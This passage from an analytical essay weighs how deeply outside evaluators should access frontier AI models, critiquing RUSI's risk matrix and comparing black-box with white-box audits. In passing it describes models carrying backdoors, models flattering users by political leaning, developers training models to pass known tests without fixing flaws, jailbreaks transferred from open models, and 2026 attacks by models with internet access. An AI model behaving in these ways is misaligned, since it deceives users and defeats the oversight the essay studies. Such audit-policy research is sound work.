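The environment access row most needs revision. Six of its eight entries are n/a, and the other two are MED for safety bypass and HIGH for access persistence. The models that attacked real organizations in 2026 did so through code tools and an internet connection, which this row covers. Under RUSI's definition, weaponization should be HIGH here, because those attacks would have been much harder without the connection. Model theft probably needs a rating too, since weights could be sent out over an open network.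 The experts held their workshops in late 2025, before any of these incidents, which may explain the missing ratings.

A better rating would not have solved the whole problem, because the developer rates the access it means to grant, and the matrix can't help with a hidden misconfiguration like the one at Irregular. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that an evaluation's environment can be wrong even when its scope is correct.

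The matrix also makes it hard to judge how well founded a rating is. Hurel and colleagues say that citations indicate the strength of the evidence, but only 12 of the 22 ratings for the four threats have one. The HIGH rating for training data and capability reconstruction has no citation, though it is plausible because training methods are most of what a rival would need.

A citation can also support a different claim from the one it is attached to. For the claim that access to training data helps with safety bypass, the matrix cites the experiment in which researchers got ChatGPT to recite training text by asking it to repeat a word. The researchers used query access to obtain training data, but they didn't show that having training data helps someone bypass a model's safeguards.

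Finally, the matrix is hard to connect to RUSI's recommended controls. Hurel and colleagues say they organized the controls by risk and access type, but their table of controls omits access types and leaves out the risk of model manipulation.

These problems make the matrix a poor scoring tool, but it is still a useful checklist. In the example, it would prompt the approver to ask what the fine-tuning tool can change, whereas a vague request for "deep access" would not. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "indicative rather than conclusive" and want regular reviews that use data from real evaluations.

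### Security as a reason to restrict access

Even with a corrected matrix, a developer would still have to decide how much risk to accept for a better test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how outside assessments should work and identifies the depth of access as a central difficulty.

Developers have a serious argument for caution. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. One of them said the countermeasures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR's later agreements with both companies suggest that the companies did not ban whole organizations from working with both, though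 they may have banned individuals from doing so.

The two kinds of mistake also differ in whether a developer can undo them. A developer that gives too little access can give more later, but it can't take back leaked weights or a training method that a rival has learned. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) make this point in *Position Paper* about weights that a developer releases publicly, and it applies equally to a leak. They add that delay has a downside too, because if current models pose little risk and future ones pose more, safety researchers may be losing the best time to study them.

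Limited access can still support useful work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. A black-box test also shows how the system behaves in practice, whatever its internal design. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs deeper access.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are unreliable for finding backdoors and unusual failures. A model accepts so many inputs that evaluators can try only a tiny share, and they have to guess which ones matter. An evaluator who can't separate the model from its filters may also not know whether the model or a filter stopped a dangerous answer. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

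In one of their examples of what deeper access could add, an evaluator wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, the evaluator can compare answers to users who call themselves conservative or liberal, but a good result covers only the questions asked. With access to activations, the model's internal numbers, the evaluator can train a small program to tell the two groups apart from those numbers. If the program fails, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers, because the model seems not to represent the difference at all. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a better program might succeed.

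Backdoors are the clearest case for deeper access. *AI Integrity* (2026) reports that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss, and recommends combining them with audits of the training data. It also warns that thorough audits of models with hundreds of billions of parameters are expensive, so access alone doesn't guarantee a thorough audit.

Much of this evidence comes from open models. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on an open model and then worked on the closed ones. This shows how powerful white-box attacks are, but it also means an evaluator can sometimes benefit from them without access to the closed model's internals.

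### How far safeguards can close the gap

The two sides are closer on weights than they first appear. Casper and colleagues favor structured access and don't ask developers to send evaluators the weights. They also describe a "flexible query API", in which the evaluator develops tests with complete access to a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on the real model. The developer could inspect each test before running it, but the evaluator couldn't follow up an unexpected result as quickly.

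Charnock and colleagues go further, calling AL2 "clearly within reach" because they consider it unlikely to pose significant security risks. AL2 includes fine-tuning, which RUSI rates HIGH for both manipulation and jailbreaks. Both assessments can be right, because fine-tuning is a primary way to change a model but may still be unlikely to cause a loss if the developer isolates the fine-tuned copy.

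Training methods are harder to protect because an evaluator can remember them. Advocates of deeper access point to practices from other industries. Casper and colleagues cite financial auditors, who work under confidentiality clauses and legal rules against conflicts of interest, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing certain information only to some members of an audit team, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. These periods would address the fear about rivals more directly than having employees watch the evaluators.

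These comparisons are helpful but imperfect. A company's accounts are less useful to a competitor than a training method that would improve the competitor's next model. Financial auditors face regulators who can punish them, while AI evaluators are mostly bound only by a contract. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that, without outside legal structures, developers may find it harder to enforce rules on auditors than on employees. But they also argue that employees may be the greater danger, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another.

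Embedding evaluators inside a company is an attempt to reconcile access with security. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, whose authors include Charnock and Casper, argues that embedded evaluators can have deeper access under stronger security controls. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

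Developers and evaluators both have something to gain from their positions on access. Developers can cite security to avoid embarrassing findings as well as to protect secrets. Reuters' sources said that, as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and *Frontier AI Auditing* have several co-authors who work for organizations that evaluate AI models, and deeper access would bring those organizations more work.

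The case for restricting access is strong when an evaluator asks for a copy of the weights or a complete training recipe. It is much weaker when the evaluator asks for log-probabilities or isolated fine-tuning, because the developer can remove most of the added risk and still allow the test.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Kembery and colleagues complain that decisions about access rest mostly on theoretical risks and benefits. Better evidence would require separate measurements of how many more dangers evaluators find with deeper access and how often that access leads to a loss.

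A developer could study the benefits of deeper access by planting flaws. It could give two equally skilled teams the same mix of clean copies of a model and 20 copies with backdoors or hidden abilities, and the same number of days to examine them. One team would have only black-box access, while the other could also fine-tune the models and inspect their activations. If the black-box team found 4 of the flaws and the other team found 14, with few false alarms, the case for deeper access would be strong. If they found 4 and 6, the difference could be luck. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the developer should also compare what the two teams find in an ordinary model.

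The losses are harder to count because breaches are rare and companies may hide them. If evaluators had completed 30 deep-access evaluations without a breach, the true breach rate could still be almost 10% per evaluation, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 evaluations without a breach. Developers would have to report how many evaluations they host and what access each one involves, as well as any incidents, because the breach rate can't be calculated from incidents alone.

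Without waiting for 300 evaluations, developers could hire people to act as dishonest evaluators, give them each type of access in turn, and measure what they take. Such a test could show how much training data a person can collect before anyone notices, or whether a backdoor can get from an isolated copy into a release. Kembery and colleagues recommend a related test, in which evaluators measure how each kind of access changes a model's dangerous abilities and its resistance to jailbreaks.

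The last comparison is between the evaluators and the developer's own staff. If 500 employees can read a training document and two of them leak it over five years, that is one leak per 1,250 person-years. If evaluators with the same access leaked at a similar rate, six of them working for four months would add about a one in 600 chance of a leak. A developer that accepts the risk from its employees would have little reason to refuse the evaluators on security grounds. If evaluators leaked ten times as often, the added risk would be about one in 60, and the developer would have a much better case for withholding the document.
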